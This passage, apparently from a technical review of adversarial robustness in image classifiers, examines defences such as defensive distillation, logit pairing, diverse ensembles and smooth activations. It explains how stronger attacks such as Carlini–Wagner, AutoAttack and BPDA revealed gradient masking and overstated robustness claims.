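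Noise augmentation is the only change in this section shown to increase the size of the perturbations a working attack needs, by 30% on MNIST and 18% on CIFAR-10. But it works through the training data, and capping the activation as well added almost nothing. Carlini and Wagner note that adversarial training increases perturbation size by much more.

Nayebi and Ganguli did offer an argument about boundaries. Their saturated networks had a few very large weights and many close to zero. For a linear classifier that compares an image with two perpendicular class prototypes $w_1$ and $w_2$, an image equal to $w_1$ changes class only if the $\ell_\infty$ budget exceeds

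$$\epsilon_{\min}=\frac{\|w_1\|_2^2}{\|w_2-w_1\|_1}.$$

Concentrating the weights in a few entries makes the denominator small compared with the numerator. In simulations, this raised the threshold, measured relative to the brightness of the image, by almost 40%, and by up to 300% with weights drawn from the saturated networks. The reasoning holds for linear classifiers, but the networks that Brendel and Bethge trained had similarly uneven weights and were not linear. One FGSM step with a repaired gradient still fooled the sigmoid version on more than 98% of the images.

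Panousis and colleagues made a similar claim for random local competition. Using a version of DeepFool, they measured larger distances to the decision boundary than in ReLU networks, especially in the directions where ReLU networks are most fragile. However, DeepFool follows gradients to the boundary, so it will overshoot or take a longer path if the network's gradients are misleading. The larger distances may therefore be real, or they may come from the same gradient problem as the high accuracy under PGD.

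## Other changes to losses: distillation, logit pairing, clustering and diversity

The MMC loss is one of many proposals that change only the training loss and keep the network's architecture. Others alter the size of the logits, gather the features of each class around a point, or train several networks to differ from one another. Breaking them rarely took as much computation as breaking k-WTA. It was usually enough to rescale the loss, run the attack for longer or use a numerically stable formula.

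### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to train a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to two networks of the same size. Both networks use a softmax with a temperature $T$:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. With two classes and logits of 5 and 0, the first class has a probability of 99.3% at $T=1$ but only 51% at $T=100$. The defence works as follows:

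1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities $p_i(x)$.
3. Train a second network at that temperature with these probabilities as labels, minimising $-\sum_i p_i(x)\log q_i(x)$, where $q_i(x)$ are the second network's probabilities.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

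The recorded probabilities contain more information than a plain label. For a badly written 7, they might show a 40% chance that the digit is a 1. Papernot and colleagues expected this information to make the second network smoother, so that small changes to the image would affect its output less.

They tested it with a targeted attack that makes large changes to a few pixels, altering at most 112 input values. The table shows how often the attack made the model predict the chosen class.

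| Temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The gradients shrank by factors of up to $10^{30}$, and Papernot and colleagues attributed the improvement to this shrinkage.

#### Why the gradients shrank

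Their mathematical argument starts from the derivative of the softmax, which contains a factor of $1/T$. For fixed logits, a higher temperature therefore makes the probabilities less sensitive to the image. But a network trained at temperature $T$ has to learn logits about $T$ times as large to produce confident probabilities, and they stay large when the temperature returns to 1. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of a network's logits added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and to 482 with distillation at $T=100$.

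The two-class case shows what this does to an attack. Suppose an ordinary network would learn a logit difference of $m(x)$ between the classes, and the distilled network learns $T\,m(x)$. At test time, its probability for the first class is $\sigma(T\,m(x))$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and the gradient of this probability is

$$T\,\sigma'(T\,m(x))\,\nabla_x m(x).$$

The predicted class changes where $m(x)=0$ for both networks, so they have the same decision boundary. The distilled network's gradient is $T$ times larger on the boundary but vanishes away from it. With $m(x)=5$ and $T=100$, the gradient contains a factor of about $e^{-500}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

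Papernot and colleagues also note that perfect training would make the second network reproduce the first exactly, so any benefit from the soft labels would come from imperfect training. They present their analysis as a first step rather than a proof.

#### Attacks on the logits

Carlini and Wagner repaired the few-pixel attack by dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax and slightly changing how the attack ranks pixels. On MNIST with $T=100$, the repaired attack reached its target for 96.4% of images and changed 36 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels on a network without distillation. They had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

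An older version of the few-pixel attack used the logits directly, which avoided the vanishing softmax gradient, but it also failed on distilled networks because it gives all logits equal importance. For example, it may reject a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 because the same pixel raises another class's logit from −40 to −20, even though that class remains almost impossible. Larger logits make such mistakes more common.

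Carlini and Wagner's second paper on the subject, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced the attack that now carries their names. For a target class $t$, it looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\,\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}z_i(x+\delta)-z_t(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\Big).$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second falls as the target's logit rises relative to the others, and $\kappa$ sets the margin by which it should exceed them. With $\kappa=0$, multiplying all logits by 100 has the same effect as multiplying $c$ by 100. The attack already searches for a suitable $c$, so distillation does not hinder it.

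This objective came from a comparison of seven candidates. Cross-entropy did worst, producing perturbations up to three times as long as those from the best objective. Its gradient was about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ near the adversarial example, so no single $c$ could balance the two terms throughout the search.

The new attack reached its target on every image tested, with or without distillation. The table gives the average size of its perturbations for typical target classes, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

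| Dataset and norm | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

The paper concludes that distillation adds almost no value. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the perturbations grew by about 80%, but at 0.023 they still fit within the usual budget of 8/255 (0.031). A test on MNIST with temperatures from 1 to 100 gives stronger evidence for the conclusion. The older attack's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, while the size of the new attack's perturbations had a correlation of only −0.05 with temperature.

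Transfer attacks also worked against distillation. With $\kappa=40$, nearly all adversarial examples crafted on an ordinary MNIST network also fooled a distilled one, while $\kappa=20$ was enough between two ordinary networks. FGSM still failed on distilled networks after the attacker divided the logits by $T$, and this remains unexplained. Someone who tested only FGSM with this fix would have wrongly concluded that the defence worked.

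### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

Logit pairing trains a network to give similar logits to two different images. In the adversarial version, the pair consists of a clean image $x$ and its attacked copy $x'$, and the penalty is added to adversarial training:

$$L(x',y)+\lambda\,\|z(x)-z(x')\| ,$$

where $z(x)$ is the vector of logits and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They reported that accuracy under white-box PGD rose from 1.5% to 27.9%.

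They also proposed two cheaper penalties that need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing compares two unrelated training images, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and logit squeezing penalises large logits in general:

$$\lambda\,\|z(x_1)-z(x_2)\|\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lambda\,\|z(x)\| .$$

On two datasets, clean logit pairing appeared to work about as well as adversarial training. This result is suspicious because the penalty contains no information about what happens when an attacker changes an image.

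All three penalties share the weakness that a network can make them ten times smaller by multiplying all its logits by 0.1, which changes none of its predictions. The cross-entropy term discourages this because small logits mean low confidence, so training settles on a compromise between the two terms. Neither term measures the distance from an image to the decision boundary. Distillation made the logits larger and squeezing makes them smaller, but their overall scale doesn't affect the predicted label.

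Adversarial pairing has a better foundation than the other two because an actual attack produces $x'$, so a low penalty means that the attack barely changes the logits. But the penalty covers only the perturbations that the training attack finds, so a vulnerable network can still have a low penalty if that attack is weak.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye re-evaluated the defence in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). They attacked the released ImageNet models under the original threat model, with targeted attacks and a budget of 16/255, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The defence's developers accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The re-evaluation therefore refutes the claim for the released models but leaves the 27.9% figure untested.

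The original threat model was also lenient, because it required the attacker to force one particular label out of 1,000, which is harder than causing any mistake. A network with 27.9% accuracy under targeted attacks could have much lower accuracy under untargeted ones, which are the more common test for a defence.

Mosbach and colleagues examined the whole family of penalties in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). They found that clean pairing and squeezing made adversarial examples harder for gradient attacks to find without making the networks robust. Adversarial pairing seemed to add some robustness, though far less than originally claimed. PGD's results depended heavily on its settings. Croce and Hein cite this study as evidence that a badly chosen step size can make PGD fail, which is one reason their own versions of PGD adjust the step size automatically.

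### The prototype loss

Mustafa and colleagues proposed a defence in 2019 that, like the MMC loss, draws the features of each class together. Their centres, which they call prototypes, are not fixed in advance. The network learns a prototype $w_j$ for each class $j$, and the loss for an image with features $g(x)$ and label $y$ is

$$\|g(x)-w_y\|_2-\frac1{L-1}\sum_{j\ne y}\Big(\|g(x)-w_j\|_2+\|w_y-w_j\|_2\Big),$$

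where $L$ is the number of classes. The first term pulls the features towards their own prototype. The terms in the sum push them away from the other prototypes and push the prototypes apart. Training adds this loss to cross-entropy.

The loss has the same weakness as the MMC loss, since it rewards distance between features without limiting how far a small change to the image can move them. It can also reward distance that has no effect on predictions. For example, multiplying all features and prototypes by ten lowers a loss of −3 to −30, although every feature keeps the same nearest prototype.

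Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with this loss at a budget of 8/255. The reported robust accuracy was 32.32%.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 89.16% |
| Square Attack | 33.91% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 8.16% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 1.13% |
| FAB, targeted | 0.71% |
| All four combined | 0.28% |

A cross-entropy attack left the MMC network without adversarial training at 89% accuracy, but here the same attack removed three quarters of the claimed robustness. The attack loss therefore cannot have been the main problem in the original evaluation, and a cross-entropy attack with better settings would have revealed most of the weakness. Changing the loss lowered accuracy by only a few more points. Accuracy under Square Attack was slightly higher than the reported figure, so that attack alone would have seemed to confirm the claim.

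### Neural collapse

The MMC loss imposes a simplex on the features, but ordinary training tends to produce one anyway. When training continues long after a network has fitted all its training images, the last layers often settle into a simple geometric pattern known as neural collapse. Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, a review of the subject, lists four properties:

1. The features of all training images in a class gather at the class mean.
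2. The class means, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and point in directions as different as possible.
3. The weight vectors of the final layer line up with the class means.
4. The network in effect chooses the class with the nearest mean.

The second property describes the same simplex as the max-Mahalanobis centres. With ten classes, any two are about 96° apart in both arrangements, measured from the middle of the simplex. Kothapalli stresses that ordinary classifiers develop this structure without any explicit constraint.

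Neural collapse thus tests the idea behind the MMC loss. If tight clusters at the corners of a simplex were enough for robustness, networks trained long enough with cross-entropy would be robust.

#### What attacks do to the simplex

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. They trained a VGG and a ResNet-18 for 400 epochs, until the features of the training images had collapsed. Then they attacked those same images with ten steps of PGD at 8/255.

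Accuracy fell to zero, and the attacked images of a class no longer formed a cluster. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 left the clusters almost unchanged, so the direction of the perturbation caused the damage, not its size.

Su and colleagues then grouped the attacked images by predicted label instead of true label, and most of the structure reappeared. The features had moved from their own class's corner of the simplex to a place close to another class's corner, which the paper calls "cluster leaping". Measured from the centre of the simplex, the angles between the new group means and the original class means were small. The attack did not require this, because it only raised the loss for the true class and did not target a particular wrong class.

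They also ran targeted attacks, which succeeded in turning every image of one class into the next class in the list. The resulting group means again had the angles of a simplex, but their lengths differed and the features around them were more scattered. A perturbation of 8/255 can therefore move an image's features the full distance between two corners of the simplex, although that distance was meant to protect the image.

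The theory of neural collapse gives no reason to expect otherwise. Much of it treats the features as free variables that training can place anywhere, regardless of the images that produce them. Su and colleagues point out that such a model cannot describe what happens when an image changes. The density argument for the MMC loss has the same limitation.

Collapse also occurs mainly in training images. Su and colleagues confirmed earlier findings that test images do not collapse in the same way, even without an attack, and the difference between training and test images was larger after robust training.

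#### Collapse in robust networks

With adversarial training, however, clean and attacked training images each formed a simplex, and the two coincided, although the attacked images were more spread out around the corners. A classifier that simply chose the class with the nearest mean could then withstand the attacks.

Networks trained with TRADES did not develop this structure, even though TRADES also produces robust classifiers. Their features varied about ten times as much as those of the adversarially trained networks. Neural collapse is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness.

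In ordinary networks, a classifier that chose the nearest class mean in an early layer labelled about 40% of the attacked images correctly, while the full network labelled none correctly. But Su and colleagues had crafted the attacks against the full network, so they tested the early-layer classifier only on transfer attacks. An attack aimed directly at that classifier might do much better.

#### Fixing the final layer to a simplex

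Some researchers cite neural collapse as a reason to fix the final layer to a simplex from the start, mainly to save parameters or speed up training. *Guiding Neural Collapse* (Markou, Ajanthan and Gould, 2024) compared fixed and learned final layers on clean images, using the median of five runs.

| Dataset and network | Learned final layer | Fixed simplex |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.97% | 84.53% |
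| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 90.34% | 72.48% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 51.29% | 48.03% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 60.02% | 61.47% |

A fixed simplex often reduces accuracy only slightly, but on VGG13 accuracy ranged from 56.9% to 90.5% across five runs. Markou and colleagues got more stable results by moving the simplex during training to the position nearest the current class means. Their experiments measured accuracy and training speed but didn't include attacks. The clearest test of a fixed simplex under attack is still the one on the MMC network without adversarial training, where AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 0%.

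Constraining the other layers is more promising in principle, because it can limit how much each layer amplifies a small change in its input, which a simplex in the last layer doesn't do. Kothapalli mentions networks that constrain the weights of every hidden layer and were reported to be more robust on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

### Ensembles trained to differ

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks. If each network had different weaknesses, an attacker would struggle to find one perturbation that fools most of them. In another paper from 2019, Pang and colleagues tried to bring this about with a diversity term in the loss. In the notation of Tramèr and colleagues, the loss for an ensemble of $M$ networks is

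$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}L_{\text{CE}}(f_m(x),y)-\alpha\,\mathcal H(f(x))-\beta\,\mathrm{Vol}^2\big(\{f_m^{\setminus y}(x)\}\big).$$

Here $f_m(x)$ is the list of class probabilities from network $m$, and $f(x)$ is the ensemble's combined prediction. The entropy $\mathcal H$ is larger when the ensemble spreads its probability over more classes. The last term scales each network's probabilities for the wrong classes, $f_m^{\setminus y}(x)$, to a vector of length 1. The volume these vectors span is zero if they all point the same way and grows as they spread apart.

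Suppose two networks both predict the true class, and there are two wrong classes. If both networks give the wrong classes probabilities of 4% and 1%, the squared volume is 0. If one gives 4% and 1% and the other gives 1% and 4%, it is 0.78. The networks can therefore score well on diversity while predicting the same class. The term is also computed only on training images, and differences there do not prevent a single perturbation from fooling all the networks.

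The strongest ensemble had a reported accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual one. Tramèr and colleagues saw no reason for the loss to make the gradients less useful to an attacker, but they found two of the published results odd. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble seemed more robust than an adversarially trained network, with 30.4% accuracy compared with 27.8%. BIM was also often a stronger attack than PGD, although the two differ only in PGD's random start.

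The attack settings may explain this. Both attacks took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget $\epsilon$, so no colour value could move more than $\epsilon$ in total. That is just enough to get from the clean image to the edge of the allowed region if every step goes the same way. But a random start can put a value too far from the edge it needs to reach. For example, a value that starts at $-\epsilon/2$ would have to move $1.5\,\epsilon$ to reach $+\epsilon$.

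Tramèr and colleagues took the released ensemble and improved the attack one change at a time.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| As published | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Brendel–Bethge attack added | 5% |
| Brendel–Bethge attack repeated | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no further difference. The Brendel–Bethge attack finished breaking the defence because it starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies, then follows the decision boundary back towards the original. The published evaluation had used many attacks, but three of them, BIM, PGD and a version with momentum, are so similar that they tend to fail together.

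### Error-correcting output codes

Verma and Swami (2019) borrowed a method that engineers use to send messages over noisy lines. Each class receives a codeword, a string of $M$ zeros and ones, and each of $M$ networks learns to predict one digit of it. Network $i$ produces a number $z_i(x)$, which a sigmoid $\sigma$ maps to a value between 0 and 1. The ensemble then chooses the class whose codeword $A_j$ is nearest:

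$$\hat y(x)=\arg\min_j\|\sigma(Z(x))-A_j\|_2,\qquad Z(x)=(z_1(x),\dots,z_M(x)).$$

If any two codewords differ in at least 8 of 16 digits, for example, the ensemble still finds the right class when three digits are completely wrong. On a noisy line, errors occur more or less at random, so four or more at once may be rare, but an attacker with access to all the networks can choose a perturbation that causes the necessary errors together. Training each network on a different task makes an attack on one less likely to carry over to the others. A white-box attacker doesn't need it to carry over, because they can follow the gradient of the whole ensemble.

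The ensemble's published accuracy was 57% at a budget of 0.031 and still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. The second figure worried Tramèr and colleagues, because an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image grey, so accuracy should be no better than chance, or 10%. Verma and Swami had instead cited the fall in accuracy at larger budgets as proof that their defence did not depend on gradient masking.

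The problem came from the code, which took a logarithm after the sigmoids and then applied a softmax, before the cross-entropy loss took a second logarithm. These steps would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic a sigmoid saturated near 1 has a computed slope of 0. The logarithm of a number close to 0 has a very large slope, and the logarithm of 0 is infinite. The attack's gradients were therefore zero, huge or undefined, even though each network was an ordinary differentiable function.

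Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss. This alone brought accuracy below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes, with five random starts per class, and counted the attack as successful if any step produced a wrong label, which brought accuracy below 5%. The full attack takes up to 4,500 PGD steps per image, far less computation than the two million evaluations used against k-WTA.

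### Common causes and different repairs

All these losses except adversarial logit pairing are computed from the network's outputs on unaltered training images. Training can reduce them by changing the scale of the logits, the position of the features or the probabilities of the wrong classes, without moving a decision boundary away from an image. Adversarial logit pairing also uses attacked images, which may be why it is the only one for which a re-evaluation found signs of lasting robustness.

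The original attacks failed for different reasons, so no single fix would have worked for all of them. On distilled networks, the gradient of the loss was too small to store, so more steps would not have helped. On the diverse ensemble, the gradient was usable but the attack stopped too early, so a new loss would have made little difference. The attack on the error-correcting ensemble first needed a stable formula and then many more attempts per image.

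The warning signs also differed. The error-correcting ensemble's appeared at large budgets, and the diverse ensemble's was that a random start weakened the attack. For distillation, the sign was the $10^{30}$-fold drop in the gradients, which the original paper had presented as the source of the defence's strength.

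## Changing the activation or the loss within adversarial training

A new activation or loss that gives no protection by itself can still be useful if it improves adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, such changes have typically raised accuracy under AutoAttack by less than five percentage points. This gain is real but smaller than the 13 points that extra training images have added for a single architecture.

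### When the training attack fails

Suppose the inner attack of adversarial training finds the perturbation $\hat\delta$ for an image. The worst loss within the budget is then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)=L(\theta,x+\hat\delta,y)+G,\qquad G\ge 0,$$

where $G$ is the part of the loss that the attack missed. Training reduces only the first term on the right. It can do this by making the network better at classifying attacked images, which is the aim, or by making the attack less effective, which lowers the first term while $G$ grows.

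A component that hides gradients makes the second outcome easy to reach, because the network never trains on hard examples. This probably happened to the adversarially trained k-WTA networks. RobustBench now lists one of them, the DenseNet-121, at 7.40% robust accuracy after one run of APGD and 30 runs of Square Attack.

### Smooth activations

ReLU causes a milder form of the same problem. Its output never jumps, but its slope does, from 0 to 1 as the input crosses zero. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, argued that these sudden changes spoil the gradients used in adversarial training. They replaced ReLU with smooth functions such as the parametric softplus,

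$$f_\alpha(x)=\frac1\alpha\log(1+e^{\alpha x}),\qquad f_\alpha'(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}},$$

which approaches ReLU as $\alpha$ grows. Take a unit whose input is −0.01 and which an attack could raise to 0.02. ReLU's output would rise by 0.02, an average slope of 0.67, but its slope at the starting point is 0, so the gradient gives the attacker no reason to push this unit. With $\alpha=10$, the softplus slope there is 0.48.

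To find out where the better gradients help, Xie and colleagues first kept ReLU on every forward pass and used the slope of softplus in place of ReLU's only on some backward passes, so the trained networks were ordinary ReLU networks with different weights. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet against a one-step attack and tested it with 200 steps of PGD, both with a budget of 4/255.

| Where training used the smooth slope | Clean | PGD, 200 steps |
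|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Inner attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

The smooth slope strengthened the attack, but it helped the weight updates more. Giving the inner attack a second step instead, which doubles its computation, added only 0.6 points of robust accuracy. Using the softplus on the forward pass as well raised accuracy under PGD to 38.7%. The best activation was SiLU, $x/(1+e^{-x})$, with 42.3%, and its clean accuracy was also slightly higher than ReLU's.

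A test with another activation, ELU, supports the idea that smoothness matters. ELU is smooth when its parameter is 1 but has a kink at zero for any other value. Raising the parameter from 1 to 2 lowered robust accuracy from 41.1% to 33.2%. With CELU, a version that stays smooth for every value, the same change lowered it by only half a percentage point.

The ImageNet figures all come from PGD, whose effect had levelled off by 200 steps. On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues used AutoAttack, and smooth activations helped much less. Compared with ReLU, GELU (another smooth function) raised robustness by 0.7 points and softplus by 2.3, while SiLU and ELU lowered it. The networks with SiLU and ELU also had higher errors on the training set, so they had trouble fitting the attacked images. The two experiments differ in dataset, network and attack, so they don't show which difference reduced the gain.

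### Letting the network choose the shape

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, let training adjust the activation. To decide which shapes to allow, they trained ordinary networks with six adjustable activations and attacked them weakly, because a strong attack would have reduced them all to zero. Networks did better when the activation gave positive outputs for negative inputs and when it bent sharply, though not infinitely sharply, near zero. Dai and colleagues combined the two properties in PSSiLU,

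$$\frac{x\,\big(\sigma(\alpha x)-\beta\big)}{1-\beta},$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $\alpha$ controls the bend and $\beta$ the outputs for negative inputs. All layers share the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the activation adds just two parameters to the network.

They then trained networks against ten-step PGD, with and without six million synthetic images from a generative model trained only on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

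| Activation and training images | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, CIFAR-10 only | 44.58% | 45.98% |
| PSSiLU, CIFAR-10 only | 44.70% | 48.26% |
| ReLU, with synthetic images | 53.67% | 59.27% |
| PSSiLU, with synthetic images | 58.21% | 61.96% |

On ResNet-18, PSSiLU made almost no difference until the synthetic images were added to the training data. Dai and colleagues found that adjustable activations fitted the attacked training images better but generalised poorly without more data.

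The reason for PSSiLU's advantage is less clear. A penalty on $\beta$ drove it to zero in the trained networks, which turned the activation into PSiLU, the version without $\beta$, and removed the positive outputs for large negative inputs. Yet on ResNet-18, networks trained with PSiLU from the start scored 3.0 points lower. Dai and colleagues conclude that the extra parameter helps training find better weights, but part of the difference could be chance variation between runs. PReLU, another activation they tested, learned to give positive outputs for negative inputs but was no more robust than ReLU on either network with the synthetic images.

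They also found mixed results for SiLU. With CIFAR-10 alone, it beat ReLU by 2.2 points on ResNet-18, although Xie and colleagues had found it harmful with one-step training. With synthetic images on the larger network, it was 4.2 points worse than ReLU. Whether a particular smooth activation helps therefore depends heavily on the rest of the training setup.

### How sharply an activation should bend

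Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RCR-AF*, proposed the activation

$$\frac1\alpha\ln(1+e^{-\alpha x})+x$$

and limited its input to a fixed range. Since $\ln(1+e^{-\alpha x})+\alpha x=\ln(1+e^{\alpha x})$, this is the parametric softplus again, and only the limit on the input is new. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RCR-AF reached 51.96% under AutoAttack at $\alpha=36$, compared with 49.82% for ReLU and 49.36% for GELU. At that setting the limit is about 1.85 in either direction, so the activation also has a ceiling, like the bounded ReLU of Zantedeschi and colleagues.

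The two-point lead over ReLU comes from a slightly unfair comparison. The ReLU and GELU figures are each the best of three runs, while the RCR-AF figure is the best across many values of $\alpha$ between 5 and 50, with one run per value, so it is partly luck. The theory behind RCR-AF is also a poor guide to choosing $\alpha$. It bounds the network's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of networks can fit random labels. This bound keeps falling as $\alpha$ grows, but the measured robustness peaks and then declines.

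Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, studied the bend more systematically. An activation's second derivative measures how quickly its slope changes. Its maximum is $\alpha/4$ for the parametric softplus (reached at zero), $\alpha/2$ for the adjustable SiLU, $x/(1+e^{-\alpha x})$, and $\alpha$ for a third family. They used DAJAT, a form of adversarial training with extra data augmentation, to train ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each family at every whole number $\alpha$ from 1 to 50. The table compares two of these networks with standard activations under AutoAttack at 8/255.

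| Activation | Largest second derivative | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| Parametric softplus | 7 | 86.65% | 54.57% |
| Adjustable SiLU | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

Robust accuracy was highest when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. The curves for the three families differed considerably when plotted against $\alpha$, but nearly coincided when plotted against the largest second derivative, up to a value of about 15. The same range was best on WideResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-100 and with two other training methods. Each setting was trained only once, so the exact peak is uncertain, but many neighbouring settings follow the same trend, which is stronger evidence than any single score.

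An activation in this range looks much like ReLU. A softplus with a maximum second derivative of 7 has $\alpha=28$, and its slope rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over an interval only 0.16 wide. That may be why ReLU did better than SiLU in this experiment, despite its kink. Sharpness can't be the only factor, though, since ELU bends more sharply than GELU and did far worse.

Yu and colleagues explain the upper end of the range by the shape of the loss as the weights change. In a network with one hidden layer, output $f$ and squared loss $\frac12(f-y)^2$, let $w$ be the weight from input $x_j$ to a hidden unit, $z$ the unit's input, $v$ its output weight and $\varphi$ the activation. The curvature of the loss in the direction of $w$ is

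$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w^2}=\big(v\,\varphi'(z)\,x_j\big)^2+(f-y)\,v\,\varphi''(z)\,x_j^2 .$$

A large second derivative $\varphi''$ can therefore make the loss curve sharply, and other researchers have linked sharply curved minima to poor generalisation. Yu and colleagues found that the average size of the loss's curvatures was smallest when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, but they measured this on networks with ordinary training. The curvatures also grew when the largest second derivative fell below 4, which the formula does not predict. Yu and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy in that range to activations that are too close to linear.

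Two other comparisons suggest caution about the range. On ImageNet, SiLU beat the softplus used by Xie and colleagues. The largest second derivative is 0.5 for SiLU and 2.5 for that softplus. The ReLU baseline of 51.37% may also be low, because RobustBench lists the ResNet-18 released with DAJAT at 52.48%. Against that network, the gain is 2.3 points instead of 3.4.

Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*. They compared ten other activations with ReLU and found that ReLU usually did best. But they judged robustness mainly by FGSM, so their ranking is weak evidence of how the activations compare under stronger attacks.

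### Modules that suppress or rescale activations

Other researchers keep the activation function and add a module that changes its inputs or outputs. Among these modules, MeanSparse has been tested most clearly against an attack that accounts for how the module works. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds the module to a network after adversarial training, in front of every activation function. The module removes small variations by replacing any value within a chosen number of standard deviations of its channel's mean with that mean. The derivative is zero in that range, which can cause gradient masking.

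An attacker can get around this with BPDA. RobustBench gives the results for three networks, two trained on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100.

| Original network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, APGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

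Under standard AutoAttack, MeanSparse appeared to add one to two points of robust accuracy to each of the three networks. With BPDA, all three modified networks were slightly less robust than the originals. Gains of this size under standard AutoAttack are therefore not reliable evidence of robustness when a module blocks gradients.

Bai, Zeng and colleagues proposed channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS) in 2021, based on the observation that attacks disturb some channels more than others. CAS tries to identify those channels for each image and reduce their activations. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared networks with and without CAS on three datasets, using two architectures and three kinds of adversarial training. CAS lowered accuracy under AutoAttack in all 18 combinations, but often raised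 it under 20-step PGD. For example, on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and standard adversarial training, CAS raised accuracy under PGD from 49.1% to 50.0% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 44.3% to 43.4%.

Their own module, A3, rescales channels instead of switching them off. They wanted to avoid the fate of k-WTA, so they replaced its hard selection of winners with a mask that has usable gradients. For activations $z$, it works as follows:

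1. Average each channel over the image and pass the averages through a small learned layer, which produces a mask value $m_c$ between 0 and 1 for each channel $c$.
2. Add up the sizes of all activations to get $s_1$, and do the same with each channel weighted by its mask value to get $s_2$.
3. Compute the factor $r=\ln(1+s_2)/\ln(1+s_1)$, which lies between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply channel $c$ by $1-[\,r\,m_c+(1-r)(1-m_c)\,]$.

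Changing the first minus sign in step 4 to a plus gives amplified activations, which the network uses only in training. One extra loss penalises the network if the weakened activations of an attacked image give a higher cross-entropy than the amplified ones. Another keeps the logits of clean and attacked images close.

With ResNet-18 and standard adversarial training, A3 raised accuracy by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but by 3.0 points under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues also tested the network with the module switched off at prediction time, and the result helps explain the difference.

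| Network | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without A3 | 49.12% | 48.19% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, module off | 51.56% | 51.62% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, module on | 58.66% | 52.33% | 47.28% |

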